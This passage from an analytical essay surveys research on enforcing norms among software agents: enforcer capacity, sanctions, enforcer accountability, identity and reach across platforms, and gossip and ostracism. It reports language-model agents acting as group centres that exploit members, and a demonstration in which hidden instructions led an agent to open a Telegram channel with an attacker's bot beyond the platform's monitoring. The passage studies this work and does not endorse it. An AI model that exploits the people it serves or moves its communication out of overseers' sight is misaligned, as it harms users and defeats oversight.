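All the failures above depend on the enforcer's capacity staying at 1,000 while the population grows. To deter violations by random inspection, the enforcer needs to check one interaction in five, which is one check per agent per day whatever the population size.

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma could easily pay for the checks. If a check costs 0.5, the enforcer can charge each agent 0.5 a day. An agent with 10 interactions earns 30 a day if everybody complies and 10, before sanctions, if everybody violates. If every agent deals with every other, the number of checks per agent grows with the population, but so does the number of profitable interactions. A charge of 0.05 per agent for each interaction covers the cost whether the number of interactions per agent is fixed or grows. Alechina and colleagues use a similar charge, in which agents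 pay a token for each post and the tokens go to other agents as rewards for finding violations.

Some designs add monitoring capacity automatically as the population grows. In *A Peer-to-Peer Normative System to Achieve Social Order*, Grizard, Vercouter and colleagues (2007) give every agent its own controller, a separate program that observes the messages the agent sends and receives. If each agent has 10 interactions a day, each controller watches 10 interactions a day, however large the population is. When a controller detects a violation, it lowers the agent's reputation and can share this with other controllers. Grizard and colleagues assume that a trusted third party deploys all the controllers, so someone must still provide one for each agent. They suggest that internet providers could host the controllers.

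In the system of Criado and colleagues, the component that tracks which norms are active can copy itself before its inbox fills up. The copy handles any norms the system adds later, while the original keeps its existing ones. This helps when the number of norms grows, but not when the original is overloaded because more agents are triggering a norm it already tracks. Criado and colleagues present the mechanism as a simple example and leave more elaborate ones to later work.

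Bond and Hagerty point out that enforcement by people can't expand at short notice. A tax inspector may promise to audit everybody who claims deductions above $100,000, but if unusually many people do so in one year, the inspector won't have enough staff to audit them all. A fee that pays for the average workload therefore doesn't protect against the sudden increases that tip a population into general violation. In the model above, the enforcer would need a capacity of 2,000 complaints a day to withstand 1,000 persistent violators instead of 500. Most of that capacity would be idle in normal times, but the agents would still have to pay for it.

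Public regulators may find it hard to add capacity even over several years. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. The European Union's AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and the paper argues that AI agents make it less clear which authority is responsible, which could delay intervention. Both problems are smaller for a marketplace that checks transactions with software, as long as the software can determine what counts as a violation.

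### Larger sanctions

An enforcer that can't make more checks could impose larger sanctions instead. Bond and Hagerty summarise the argument, usually credited to Becker, that an authority can spend less on detection and raise the penalty so that offenders expect the same punishment as before. If an enforcer checks 1,000 interactions a day, raising the sanction from 10 to 40 lets it deter violations among 4,000 agents instead of 1,000. At that rate of checking, the largest population it can manage is 100 times the sanction.

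With a million agents, the sanction would have to be 10,000. An agent that earns 30 a day would need 333 days to pay it, for a violation that gained it 2. Few agents are likely to have that much to lose, and an agent that can return under a new identity doesn't have to pay at all. If the enforcer punishes an innocent agent by mistake, that agent loses almost a year's earnings.

Severe but rare punishment also depends on offenders who calculate well. Kleiman accepts that it would work on perfectly rational people, even if it came at random and long after the offence. But he argues that many offenders are impulsive and poorly informed, and that swift, predictable punishment usually deters them better. Likewise, if fines are rare, a software agent that learns from experience may violate a norm many times before it is first fined.

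Violations also differ in seriousness. If a minor violation already carries the largest possible sanction, an agent that is going to violate the norm has little reason to limit the damage. Bond and Hagerty let their agents choose between no crime, moderate crime and severe crime, and find that a lower sanction for moderate crime during a crime wave can reduce severe crime and sometimes leads to no crime at all.

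This happens because the authority investigates whichever agent looks worse. If one agent switches from severe to moderate crime while the other does not, it is less likely to be investigated. If the sanction for moderate crime is also low enough, the agent gains by switching, so severe crime by both agents is no longer stable. But once both have switched, each again has a 50% chance of investigation. That can make even moderate crime unprofitable, in which case both stop.

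Lower sanctions for moderate crime can do harm when there is no crime wave, since they may tempt agents that would otherwise have obeyed. Bond and Hagerty show that adding investigators also backfires under some conditions. More investigations make it more likely that nobody offends, but raise the risk for moderate offenders faster than for severe ones. Some agents that would have committed a moderate crime then have little reason not to commit a severe one. Better information about whom to investigate doesn't have this drawback in their model, so it can be a better use of the same money.

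### Concentrating on a few violators

An overloaded enforcer can also concentrate its existing capacity on a particular group, place or type of offence until violations there become rare, and then move on, as Kleiman recommends. Kulick and colleagues find that targeted enforcement is more efficient than unfocused enforcement, though they note that their simple models leave out real-world complications.

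In the population of 10,000 agents where everybody violates the norm, an enforcer that picks at random from all 50,000 complaints catches 2% of violations and deters nobody. If it instead announces that it will act only on complaints against 400 named agents, it can punish a quarter of the 4,000 violations they commit each day. The average sanction for these agents is then 2.5, which is more than they gain by violating.

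Once the 400 agents comply, complaints against them almost disappear, and the enforcer can add another 400 to the list. After 25 rounds, the whole population complies, and the enforcer has never handled more than 1,000 complaints a day. Agents not yet on the list have no reason to fear punishment, but a 2% chance of punishment wasn't deterring them either. Their victims have to wait, which may be hard to justify when some violations are serious.

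The method works only if agents know they are on the list. Kleiman stresses that offenders may not notice even a large change in their risk, so the authority should tell them directly. The enforcer also needs to recognise the same agent from one day to the next, because otherwise an agent could get off the list by changing its name.

Some agents may violate the norm however they are punished, perhaps because they are faulty. Five hundred such agents would use up all the capacity the enforcer needs for the others. Fining them repeatedly doesn't stop them, so the enforcer has to remove them or block their actions.

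### Threats that are rarely carried out

A small enforcer can control a large population if agents believe its threats, because it then has very few violations to punish. Kleiman observes that the total amount of punishment is small when punishment is very lenient or very severe, and highest in between. The same pattern appears when the sanction stays at 10 and the detection probability varies. An enforcer that could catch 30% of violations among 10,000 calculating agents would have nobody to punish. One that catches 10% would face 50,000 violations a day and impose 5,000 sanctions without deterring anyone.

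But agents also violate norms by accident, and a threat doesn't prevent accidents. If 1% of interactions involve an accidental violation, a population of 100,000 produces 5,000 complaints a day from accidents alone. An enforcer that can handle 1,000 a day gets to only a fifth of them, which puts it exactly at the tipping point. In any larger population, accidents take up so much of its time that deliberate violations become worthwhile.

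Agents may also stop believing the threat of punishment before the enforcer reaches its limit. Tabarrok contrasts his model, in which everyone knows the true probability of punishment, with a 1991 model by Sah, in which people estimate it from what they see. In Sah's model, people who see a lot of crime conclude that punishment is unlikely and become more willing to commit crime. A group of agents that happens to see several unpunished violations could therefore start breaking the norm while the enforcer still has spare capacity.

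## Would a third party with unlimited capacity still fail in a large population?

A third party that could examine any number of interactions instantly, without needing more resources as the population grew, could still fail. Workload would no longer limit how many agents it could manage, but it might abuse its power, for instance by fining innocent agents and keeping the money, which is a failure of accountability. It might also lack reach, meaning that it can't observe violators or has nothing to take away from them.

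*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's (2007) Nobel lecture in economics, traces the problem of holding an enforcer to account back at least to the Roman poet Juvenal. Juvenal thought it useless to set guards over wives, because nobody could trust the guards either. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Letting each guard watch several others doesn't solve the problem, because "the capacity for guarding may be exhausted". Unlimited capacity would prevent this exhaustion, but somebody would still have to watch the last guard. The agents could do so themselves if they could leave an enforcer that abused them.

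### The threat of leaving

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models whether the threat of leaving is enough. Agents form groups in which one member, the centre, makes decisions for the others. The *m* members, including the centre, split a fixed cost of κ per round equally, so each member's share is κ/*m*. An enforcer with unlimited capacity fits this assumption well, because its cost doesn't rise as agents join. Every member except the centre also loses ℓ per round by giving up control, so joining is worthwhile only if the saving, κ − κ/*m*, is at least ℓ.

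The centre can exploit a member, which transfers *d* per round from the member to the centre. The model does not specify how, so the transfer could represent embezzlement or favouritism. The victim may then leave, which harms the centre only by increasing its share of the fixed cost.

Suppose that κ is 10 and *d* is 1, that victims always leave before the next round, and that the group has a 90% chance of continuing after each round. In a group of ten, each member pays 1. If the centre exploits one member, it gains 1, but the victim leaves and the remaining nine pay 10/9 each, or about 1.11. The centre then pays about 0.11 more in every later round. The group lasts another 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 rounds on average, so the centre's expected extra payments total 1, which equals its gain from exploiting the member.

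| Members | Cost per member | Rise in the centre's cost per round if one leaves | Centre's total expected loss | Gain from exploiting one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 1 |

When a member leaves, the others have to take over its share of the cost. In a larger group that share is smaller and more members split it, so doubling the size of the group cuts the centre's loss to about a quarter.

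For the general case, let δ be the probability that the group continues after each round, and *L* the number of rounds before a member has a chance to leave. Let α be the probability that a victim notices the exploitation and leaves when that chance comes. The centre collects *d* in each of the *L* rounds, provided the group continues, so its expected gain is

*d*(1 + δ + … + δ<sup>*L*−1</sup>) = *d*(1 − δ<sup>*L*</sup>) / (1 − δ).

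A departure raises the centre's cost per round by κ/(*m* − 1) − κ/*m*, which equals κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)). This happens with probability α, starts after *L* rounds and lasts as long as the group does, so the expected loss is

α × κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)) × δ<sup>*L*</sup> / (1 − δ).

The centre has no reason to exploit anybody if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which is true when

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδ<sup>*L*</sup> / (*d*(1 − δ<sup>*L*</sup>)).

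With α = 1, κ = 10, δ = 0.9, *L* = 1 and *d* = 1, the right-hand side is 90. Since 10 × 9 is 90, the largest accountable group has ten members. Doubling κ to 20 raises the right-hand side to 180, but the largest group grows only to 13, because 14 × 13 is 182. A group of 1,000 would need κ to be 111,000, and each member would pay 111 a round instead of 1.

The limit also falls if members find it harder to leave. If κ is 10 and victims leave only half the time, the largest accountable group has seven members. If they always leave but have to wait five rounds, it has four.

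A centre whose group is too large can profit from exploiting several members at once. In a group of 20, exploiting ten members gains the centre 10. When they leave, its cost per round rises from 0.5 to 1, so it loses 4.5 over the nine expected later rounds. Its net gain is 5.5. In the remaining group of ten, further exploitation is no longer profitable.

If no group can safely have more than ten members, a population of 1,000 needs at least 100 centres. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove when a population can be divided this way, but don't claim that agents will arrive at such a division. Agents save more in larger groups, so they have a reason to join groups where the centre has less reason to treat them well.

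### Simulations with language-model agents

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested language-model agents in five matched pairs of simulations. Each simulation had 30 agents based on GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, and lasted 20 periods of five rounds. In each pair, one simulation began with all the agents in a single group under a randomly chosen centre, while the other began with independent agents who could volunteer to become a centre. Agents could change groups only between periods. Victims always noticed and had to leave at the end of the period, although they could often rejoin later. Given the payoffs, groups of three to seven members were worth joining and small enough to be accountable.

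The agents didn't settle into groups of three to seven members. Groups grew because members wanted to share the cost with more agents. Then centres exploited members, the victims left, and new groups formed and grew. Two or more groups of three to seven existed at some point in all ten simulations, and in 117 of the 200 periods. But some groups grew to 14, and agents spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of three to seven.

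After the first period, members were exploited 52.9% of the time in the simulations that began with one large group and 42.2% of the time in the others. Sharing costs made the agents better off in total, but in the simulations that began with one group, the centres took 104.4% of the benefit, so the other members were worse off on average than if they had stayed independent. In the others, the centres took 91.9%.

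Centres kept exploiting members even though every victim had to leave, partly because the centres could replace them. The formula assumes that nobody replaces a departing member. In the simulations, agents saw only how a centre had treated them, so when choosing a group they couldn't tell whether its centre had exploited others.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the same decisions Luna had faced, without showing it Luna's answers. Both models volunteered to become a centre more than 96% of the time. As centres, Sol began exploiting at least one more member in 41.8% of 1,988 decisions, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Both did so more often in groups larger than seven, but the rates in groups of three to seven were still 31% for Sol and 21% for Luna. Group size therefore mattered, but the theoretical limit wasn't a sharp boundary.

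In 440 of these decisions, Sol exploited members and Luna did not. In explaining these decisions, Luna mostly cited the higher costs it would face after members left, while Sol more often predicted that other agents would soon replace them. These explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions. The instructions also told every agent to maximise its own payoff and called exploitation "alternative treatment", so the rates don't show how the models would behave if asked to serve their members.

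### Holding a large enforcer to account

The limit on group size applies when only the departure of individual victims restrains the centre. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that auditing, reputation, legal sanctions or collective exit could keep the centre accountable in larger groups.

Collective exit can reverse the effect of size. Suppose that a group has 1,000 members, with κ at 10 and the other values as before, and that everybody leaves if the centre exploits one of them. The centre's loss then rises from 0.01 per round to 10, or about 90 in total, for a gain of 1. But a partial boycott achieves little, because the loss per member is so small in a large group that 918 of the other 999 members would have to leave before the centre lost as much as it gained.

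Medieval merchants faced a similar problem, since a ruler could either protect foreign merchants and tax their trade or rob them. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds emerged because they let rulers make believable promises of protection. Greif's later chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* explains why individual merchants could not make these promises believable by staying away. Once trade had grown to its most efficient level, the future taxes of one additional merchant were worth almost nothing to the ruler, who could gain more by seizing that merchant's goods.

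Merchants sometimes succeeded by acting together. Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily charged a group of Jewish traders a 10% tariff rather than the 5% that Islamic law specified. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he removed the extra tariff. Merchants found it harder to organise a response when a ruler abused only some of them, because news travelled slowly and they could disagree about whether he had broken an agreement.

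An embargo also gives merchants a reason to break it. As trade shrinks, each remaining merchant becomes more valuable to the ruler, who can then credibly promise to treat him well. The same is true in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model. If all but nine of the other members have left, the centre no longer gains by exploiting those nine, so they have less reason to leave. According to Greif, guilds overcame this by punishing members who broke an embargo. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) disagree, arguing that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but did not need to enforce embargoes internally.

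An auditor that fines the enforcer could deter abuse without an embargo, and the fine needed doesn't depend on the number of members. But someone must then hold the auditor to account. Hurwicz thinks this chain of guards can end in practice. Some rules need no human guard. For example, a device that slashes tyres can enforce a ban on leaving a car park by the wrong exit. More importantly, some officials are honest and have enough power or respect to restrain those below them. Hurwicz thinks such people may be rare, but that elections can help even where there are none. An election works much like collective exit because it lets voters act together to remove an official.

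Whether an enforcer gains from exploiting a member also depends on how it earns its income. In the model, the centre benefits from members only because they share its costs. If it also earned a profit of 0.2 per round from each member, it would lose at least 1.8 over the nine expected later rounds when a member left, however large the group was, so exploiting a member for a gain of 1 would never be worthwhile. This protection is weaker if other members take over the victim's business. For example, a marketplace with 1,000 sellers of the same product may lose almost no commission when one of them leaves.

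### Reaching the violators

Even an honest enforcer can't do much unless it sits between the agents and has a resource they all need. A marketplace usually meets both conditions, because orders and payments pass through it and sellers want access to its customers. Gnutella, which had no central server, met neither.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines this problem for language-model agents that work across organisations. It distinguishes three settings by which rules the agents share.

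| Setting | Position between the agents | Resource an enforcer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | It controls the channels that the agents use | Permission to act, or to run at all |
| Several organisations agree on shared rules | A shared platform, although each organisation keeps its own records | Access to the platform |
| Open environment with no common authority | None by default | None by default |

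Even when organisations share rules, an enforcer can't necessarily see everything their agents do. Each organisation logs what its own agents do, and nobody can combine those logs to find out who caused a failure unless the organisations build a common system for identities and records. An organisation also can't reverse an action on its own once the action has affected somebody else. If an agent sends confidential data to another company, its owner has to rely on that company's cooperation, a contract or the courts.

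In an open environment, agents don't share a platform, so there is no natural place from which to monitor all of them. No one has the authority to give every agent a verifiable identity either. A commercial platform can identify its own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable provider. A violator can therefore return as a new agent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people.

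Reid and colleagues note that technical standards for verifiable identities already exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically, but it is unclear who would have the authority or money to do the same for agents.

Agents can also leave a system that an enforcer controls. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which attackers used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and accept messages from their bot over Telegram, a messaging service. Checking more messages on the original platform wouldn't reveal what the agent and the bot said to each other on Telegram.

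If a failure spreads across several systems, each operator can stop only its own part. For example, if agents on many platforms use a compromised tool, removing it from one registry leaves it available in others. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but no comparable mechanism can pause agents across unrelated platforms. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for imposing such a pause.

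Some services let an enforcer reach agents in otherwise open environments. In January 2026, Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia, which lets some cardholders authorise an AI agent to make purchases. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. A payment network could therefore refuse agents that break its rules. But it couldn't enforce a norm against leaking data, because an agent can leak data without making a payment.

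Reid and colleagues drew on existing research and conversations with companies, not measurements of how often enforcement fails. They found that organisations rarely choose to connect agents across business functions. Their report is therefore better evidence of what an enforcer would lack in an open environment than of how much harm that lack already causes.

### Population size, ownership and jurisdiction

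Accountability depends on the number of agents under each enforcer, not on the total population. In the model of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a million agents in groups of ten are as safe as ten agents in one group. If all million share one enforcer, the threat of one victim leaving has almost no effect.

A third party's reach depends mainly on who owns the agents and the systems they use, and which laws apply to them. A company that runs a million agents on its own computers can shut down any of them. If two agents belong to companies in different countries that have no agreement, neither company can shut down the other's agent, even though there are only two of them. If an identity scheme covers 80% of agents and they meet at random, it covers both sides of about 64% of interactions, whether there are 1,000 agents or a million.

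Larger populations often have more owners and span more jurisdictions, so a third party's reach may get worse as the population grows. But agreements can extend that reach without reducing the number of agents. Reid and colleagues compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. The flight is still routine because both countries follow a shared international framework.

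Greater reach can make an enforcer less accountable. If a platform controls something that agents can't get elsewhere, it can punish violators by excluding them, but agents it abuses will also hesitate to leave. In the earlier example, if only one victim in ten leaves, α falls to 0.1 and the largest accountable group shrinks from ten members to three. The traders who faced the higher tariff in Sicily could take their goods to Tunisia, but agents that depend on a single platform have no such alternative, so they need other protection against abuse, such as an auditor that can fine the platform.

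## How can agents enforce a norm without an outside authority?

Agents without an outside enforcer can make a violation unprofitable by changing how they treat the violator. The victim can retaliate in kind, refuse to deal with the violator again, or warn other agents. If enough agents act on the warnings, the violator runs out of partners.

### Retaliation

Suppose that two agents play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and that after each interaction there is a probability *w* that they will meet again. One of them violates the norm and gains 2. If the victim then violates in every later interaction, the violator does best to keep violating too, so it earns 1 each time instead of 3. The two agents can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) more interactions, so retaliation deters when

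2 × *w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 2, or *w* ≥ 1/2.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this effect of future meetings on present behaviour the "shadow of the future".

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues object that if agents can't avoid each other, the victim has to break the norm to enforce it, which can start a spiral of violations that hurts both sides. If *w* is 0.9, the agents can expect nine more interactions, and each loses 18 through retaliation. Another agent that sees only the retaliation may also mistake the victim for a violator.

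Accidents can trigger retaliation too. Suppose two abiding agents each copy what the other did last time, and one violates the norm by mistake. The other violates it in the next round, while the first goes back to abiding, and they keep taking turns violating it from then on. Each alternately earns 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round instead of 3. A second mistake can leave them both violating the norm, earning 1 each per round. Language-model agents may be even less forgiving. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which such agents often responded to a single violation by never abiding again.

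### Refusing to deal

An agent can refuse to deal with a violator without breaking the norm. In the 2009 article by Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues, the norm explicitly permits agents to refuse partners they know have violated it. Refusing also earns the victim more than retaliating if it can find another partner who abides by the norm, because it earns 3 with an abiding partner and only 1 when both sides violate.

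Fines are harder to impose than ostracism, because agents can refuse to deal with a violator without its cooperation. In *Friends No More*, an earlier paper on ostracism, Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer ask how anyone could fine an agent that refuses to pay.

If agents only refuse to deal with those who have cheated them personally, a violator can still cheat everybody once. In a population of 100 where the other 99 agents abide by the norm, it can collect 5 from each, or 495 in total, before it runs out of partners. An abiding agent earns 3 per interaction, so it needs 165 interactions to earn as much. An agent that plans to leave before then does better by cheating everyone it meets.

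### Gossip

Gossip reduces the number of agents that a violator can cheat. If each victim warns four agents that haven't yet heard about the violator, and all five then refuse to deal with it, the violator loses five partners with each offence. It runs out of partners after about 20 offences, having earned 100, and an abiding agent passes that total in its 34th interaction. In a population of *n* agents where each victim warns *k* others, the violator can cheat about (*n* − 1)/(*k* + 1) agents.

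This calculation assumes that victims report offences, but they may not. Ali and Miller (2016) show in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* that a victim may prefer to start cheating its other partners instead, because it has already lost one partner and has less future business to protect. They find that if agents exclude violators permanently, this temptation is so strong that ostracism can support no more cooperation than two partners could sustain by themselves. Ostracism can do better if agents eventually forgive violators.

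Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, studies how far gossip should travel among agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent forms an opinion between −1 and 1 of the agents it observes, then averages its opinions with those of all agents within a set distance. Averaging spreads a warning but also weakens it. If one agent's opinion of a violator is −1 and its two neighbours have no opinion, which counts as 0, all three hold an opinion of −1/3 after averaging.

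Wu finds that how far gossip spreads affects cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma and in Harvest, a game in which agents collect apples that stop growing back in areas they have picked bare. Agents in Harvest can also temporarily remove each other from the game. In earlier research, they learned to preserve the apples by removing competitors rather than by picking less. With gossip, they became more peaceful and collected more apples. However, Wu makes an agent's reputation part of its reward, so a bad reputation hurts the agent even if nobody refuses to deal with it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how gossip spreads than of whether refusing to deal with violators would be enough to deter violations.

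### Reputation in a file-sharing network

Grizard and colleagues also reject fines, because fines require some way to force autonomous agents to pay. Instead, the controllers described earlier lower a violator's reputation, and other agents can then stop dealing with the violator.

Grizard and colleagues describe a system with two kinds of norm. Rules come from an authority, apply to every agent and state the penalty for breaking them. Conventions are what a particular group expects, and each member decides how to respond when an agent breaks one. In a file-sharing network, for example, a convention could set how far a search travels from user to user. Agents looking for rare files would prefer long searches, while agents looking for common files would prefer short ones that don't slow the network down. Each agent could replace neighbours that don't share its preference, so communities with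 a shared convention would form. Grizard and colleagues had implemented only the rules when they published.

One experiment tested a rule that agents must pass on their neighbours' searches. The network had 50 agents, each with between two and five neighbours. An agent's reputation began at 0.8, rose by 0.01 when it passed on a search and fell by 0.02 when it failed to. Neighbours removed any agent whose reputation fell below 0.5. After five cycles, one agent began ignoring half the searches it received. Its neighbours started to remove it around cycle 9, it stopped receiving files at cycle 11, and by cycle 12 no agent was passing on its searches.

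Agents can free ride a lot under these settings. An agent that ignores half of all searches loses 0.005 per search on average, so its reputation takes about 60 searches to fall from 0.8 to 0.5. An agent that ignores one search in three loses nothing on average, because two gains of 0.01 cancel one loss of 0.02. If the penalty were 0.04 instead, an agent could ignore only one search in five without losing reputation.

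The rule requires agents to pass on searches only from neighbours they trust, so an agent doesn't break the rule by cutting off a violator. An agent that loses all its neighbours is removed permanently, because it has no searches to pass on and can't rebuild its reputation. The agents themselves decide whom to cut off, but a trusted third party has to provide the controllers, so the system is not purely self-enforcing.

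### Ostracism

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues distinguish ostracising a violator from merely avoiding it. Agents that ostracise a violator also stop it from dealing with anybody else. In their model, this is possible because agents in a network depend on each other to find partners.

An agent that wants to interact picks one of its neighbours at random. It can either interact with that neighbour or ask for a list of the neighbour's neighbours, pick one of those and continue in the same way. The agents between it and its eventual partner are relays. After the two partners play the prisoner's dilemma, either can tell the relays what the other did.

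There are three types of agent:

- Meek agents always abide by the norm. They give their full list of neighbours to anybody who asks, and they never gossip.
- Violators behave like meek agents, except that they always violate the norm.
- Enforcers abide by the norm but block any agent that violates it against them, and they tell the relays about the violation. An enforcer that hears about a violation as a relay also blocks the violator. Enforcers refuse to interact with agents they have blocked and give them an empty list of neighbours.

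Enforcers can use one-way blocking, where they still include the violator in the lists they give to other agents, or two-way blocking, where they leave it out.

For example, suppose a violator, V, has two neighbours, A and B, both enforcers. A is also linked to an enforcer, C, and a meek agent, D. B is also linked to another enforcer, E. The network has no other links.

| Stage | What happens | Agents V can still reach |
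|---|---|---|
| Start | Nobody knows that V is a violator | A, B, C, D, E |
| First offence | V finds C through A and cheats it. C blocks V and tells A, which also blocks V | B, E |
| Second offence | V finds E through B and cheats it. E blocks V and tells B, which also blocks V | None |

B doesn't hear about the first offence, because C tells only the relay. After that offence, D is safe from V's searches, even though D is meek and has never heard of V, because V could reach D only through A.

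After the second offence, V can no longer start an interaction, but others may still start one with V. With one-way blocking, D can ask A for a list of A's neighbours, find V on it and choose V as a partner. Since D is meek, V could cheat D repeatedly. Two-way blocking prevents this because A leaves V off the list, and V is then completely isolated. If B were meek instead of an enforcer, V could cheat B in every round and would never be isolated.

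### Results of the first simulations

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues simulated 100 agents for 1,000 rounds, with each agent looking for one partner per round. They varied the share of violators from 0% to 50% and the share of enforcers from none to all of the remaining agents. They ran each combination 50 times on three kinds of network: trees, random networks, and small-world networks, which are mostly regular but have a few random links.

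Violations became less common as enforcers replaced meek agents. Trees were the best networks for isolating violators because only one path connects any two agents in a tree, so a single enforcer can cut a violator off from a whole branch. In the other networks, the violator can often find another route.

As more enforcers block violators, the violators are left with only meek agents and each other as partners. When violators made up 20% of the population and all other agents were enforcers, violations rose slightly in random and small-world networks because the violators had found paths to each other, and each interaction between them counted as two violations. In these networks, two-way blocking protected meek agents better than one-way blocking, especially when there were many enforcers. In trees, the type of blocking made little difference.

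Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues had not yet worked out whether blocking makes abiding by the norm more profitable than violating it. Given the payoffs, the answer depends on which partners a violator has left. In a population of 50 enforcers, 40 meek agents and ten violators, where every enforcer blocks every violator, each violator can interact only with the 40 meek agents and the nine other violators. If it picks partners at random, it earns about 4.3 per interaction, while an enforcer earns 3. Violators therefore earn less overall only if blocking also leaves them with fewer interactions.

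Blocked violators earn less when there are more of them, because they are bad partners for each other. With 21 enforcers, 29 meek agents and 50 violators, each violator can choose between the meek agents and the other violators, and earns only about 2.5 per interaction.

Two-way blocking can also isolate the enforcer. An enforcer starts each search from its list of neighbours, and two-way blocking removes violators from that list. If all its neighbours are violators, the enforcer cannot start a search, even though violators in this model relay searches as reliably as meek agents.

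### Violators that avoid enforcers

In their 2009 article, Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues let some violators identify enforcers: when an enforcer reports a violation to the relays, any violator among the relays learns who the enforcer is and can avoid it from then on. They also tested the enforcers' tactics separately, in more than 550,000 simulations with 10 to 200 agents. The table gives the average change in the share of a violator's possible interactions that ended in a violation.

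| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50% enforcers instead of 10% | −17.8 |
| Enforcers leave violators off the lists they give to others | −7.4 |
| Enforcers give violators an empty list | −3.1 |
| Enforcers tell relays about violations | −0.3 |
| Tree instead of random network | +13.4 |

Trees were the best networks in the first simulations, where only enforcers could use gossip, but became the worst once violators could use it too. Agents near the centre of a tree relay many interactions, so they hear a lot of gossip. Enforcers never made up more than half the population, so violators that knew whom to avoid could easily find other victims.

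In simulations with fewer rounds than agents, gossip reduced violations by 1.15 percentage points because enforcers quickly learned who the violators were. It increased violations by 0.4 points when there were more rounds than agents, because by then violators had identified the enforcers. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest that enforcers should gossip only to relays they trust, or only when the system is new.

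The article also introduces a way to check gossip. Partners encrypt the messages they send each other through the relays, so the relays can't read them. To report a violation, a victim sends the relays the decrypted message. The relays encrypt it again with the recipient's public key and check that the result matches the message they passed along earlier. This prevents agents from inventing violations, but it can't make a victim report a real one, which is the problem Ali and Miller identify.

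Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues also prove limits on the number of violations. If all agents refuse to deal with known violators, any two agents can have at most one interaction in which somebody violates the norm. Ten violators in a population of 100 could then commit at most 990 violations. If all agents also use the other three tactics, a violator can commit only one violation per neighbour, as V did in the example. With ten neighbours each, the ten violators could commit at most 100 violations. This limit depends on the number of neighbours, not the size of the population, but it holds only if every agent enforces the norm.

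Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues advise designers who can choose the network's shape to use a tree only if they also control every agent that isn't at the end of a branch, which would again make the network depend on a central authority. Otherwise, they recommend random networks, including for sensor networks where the only violators are broken devices. A broken device can't hide from enforcers, but in a tree it could cut off all the devices beyond it.

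### What the simulations leave out

The first simulations assume that all gossip is true, agents never violate the norm by accident, enforcers are honest, nobody changes strategy, enforcement is free and the network stays the same.

Accidental violations would be a serious problem because enforcers never forgive. Suppose that every agent is an enforcer, and that one of them has ten neighbours and violates the norm by accident in 1% of its interactions. Each accident permanently closes the link where it happens, so the agent would have no links left after about 1,000 interactions.

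A dishonest enforcer could also abuse its position. Some agents are the only connection between two parts of a network. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues note that a violator in this position could threaten to split the network if others enforced the norm against it. More links would weaken this threat but also give violators more routes to their victims.

Violations fall in the simulations because violators lose access to victims. The violators never change their behaviour, so the results don't show that ostracism deters anyone. Agents that compared their expected earnings might start to abide by the norm once violating it earned them less, but enforcers might also stop enforcing it if doing so reduced their earnings.

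### Language-model agents that cut ties

Ren and colleagues built RepuNet, a reputation system for language-model agents. After each interaction, an agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation, gives it a score between −1 and 1, and decides whether to keep the partner as a contact. It can also gossip about the partner to another agent. The listener judges how credible the gossip is, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip turned out not to be credible. Agents make all these decisions themselves, without a formula.

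The main experiments used 20 agents based on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They played a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one used here. In a second scenario, they decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that helped everybody but inconvenienced participants. In a third, investors gave money to trustees, who could break their promises about sharing the returns. The table shows the cooperation rate in the last five rounds, averaged across five runs.

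| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With RepuNet, cooperative agents formed close groups and cut ties with agents that had bad reputations. Results in the prisoner's dilemma were similar with two other models. RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

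Gossip added only two to four percentage points. An agent in RepuNet can't add a contact it has only heard about, so gossip can affect its contacts only by leading it to drop one. But agents rarely gossiped about bad behaviour. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of gossip was positive, which gave listeners little reason to drop anybody. In a population of only 20, each agent may also learn about most of the others from its own interactions.

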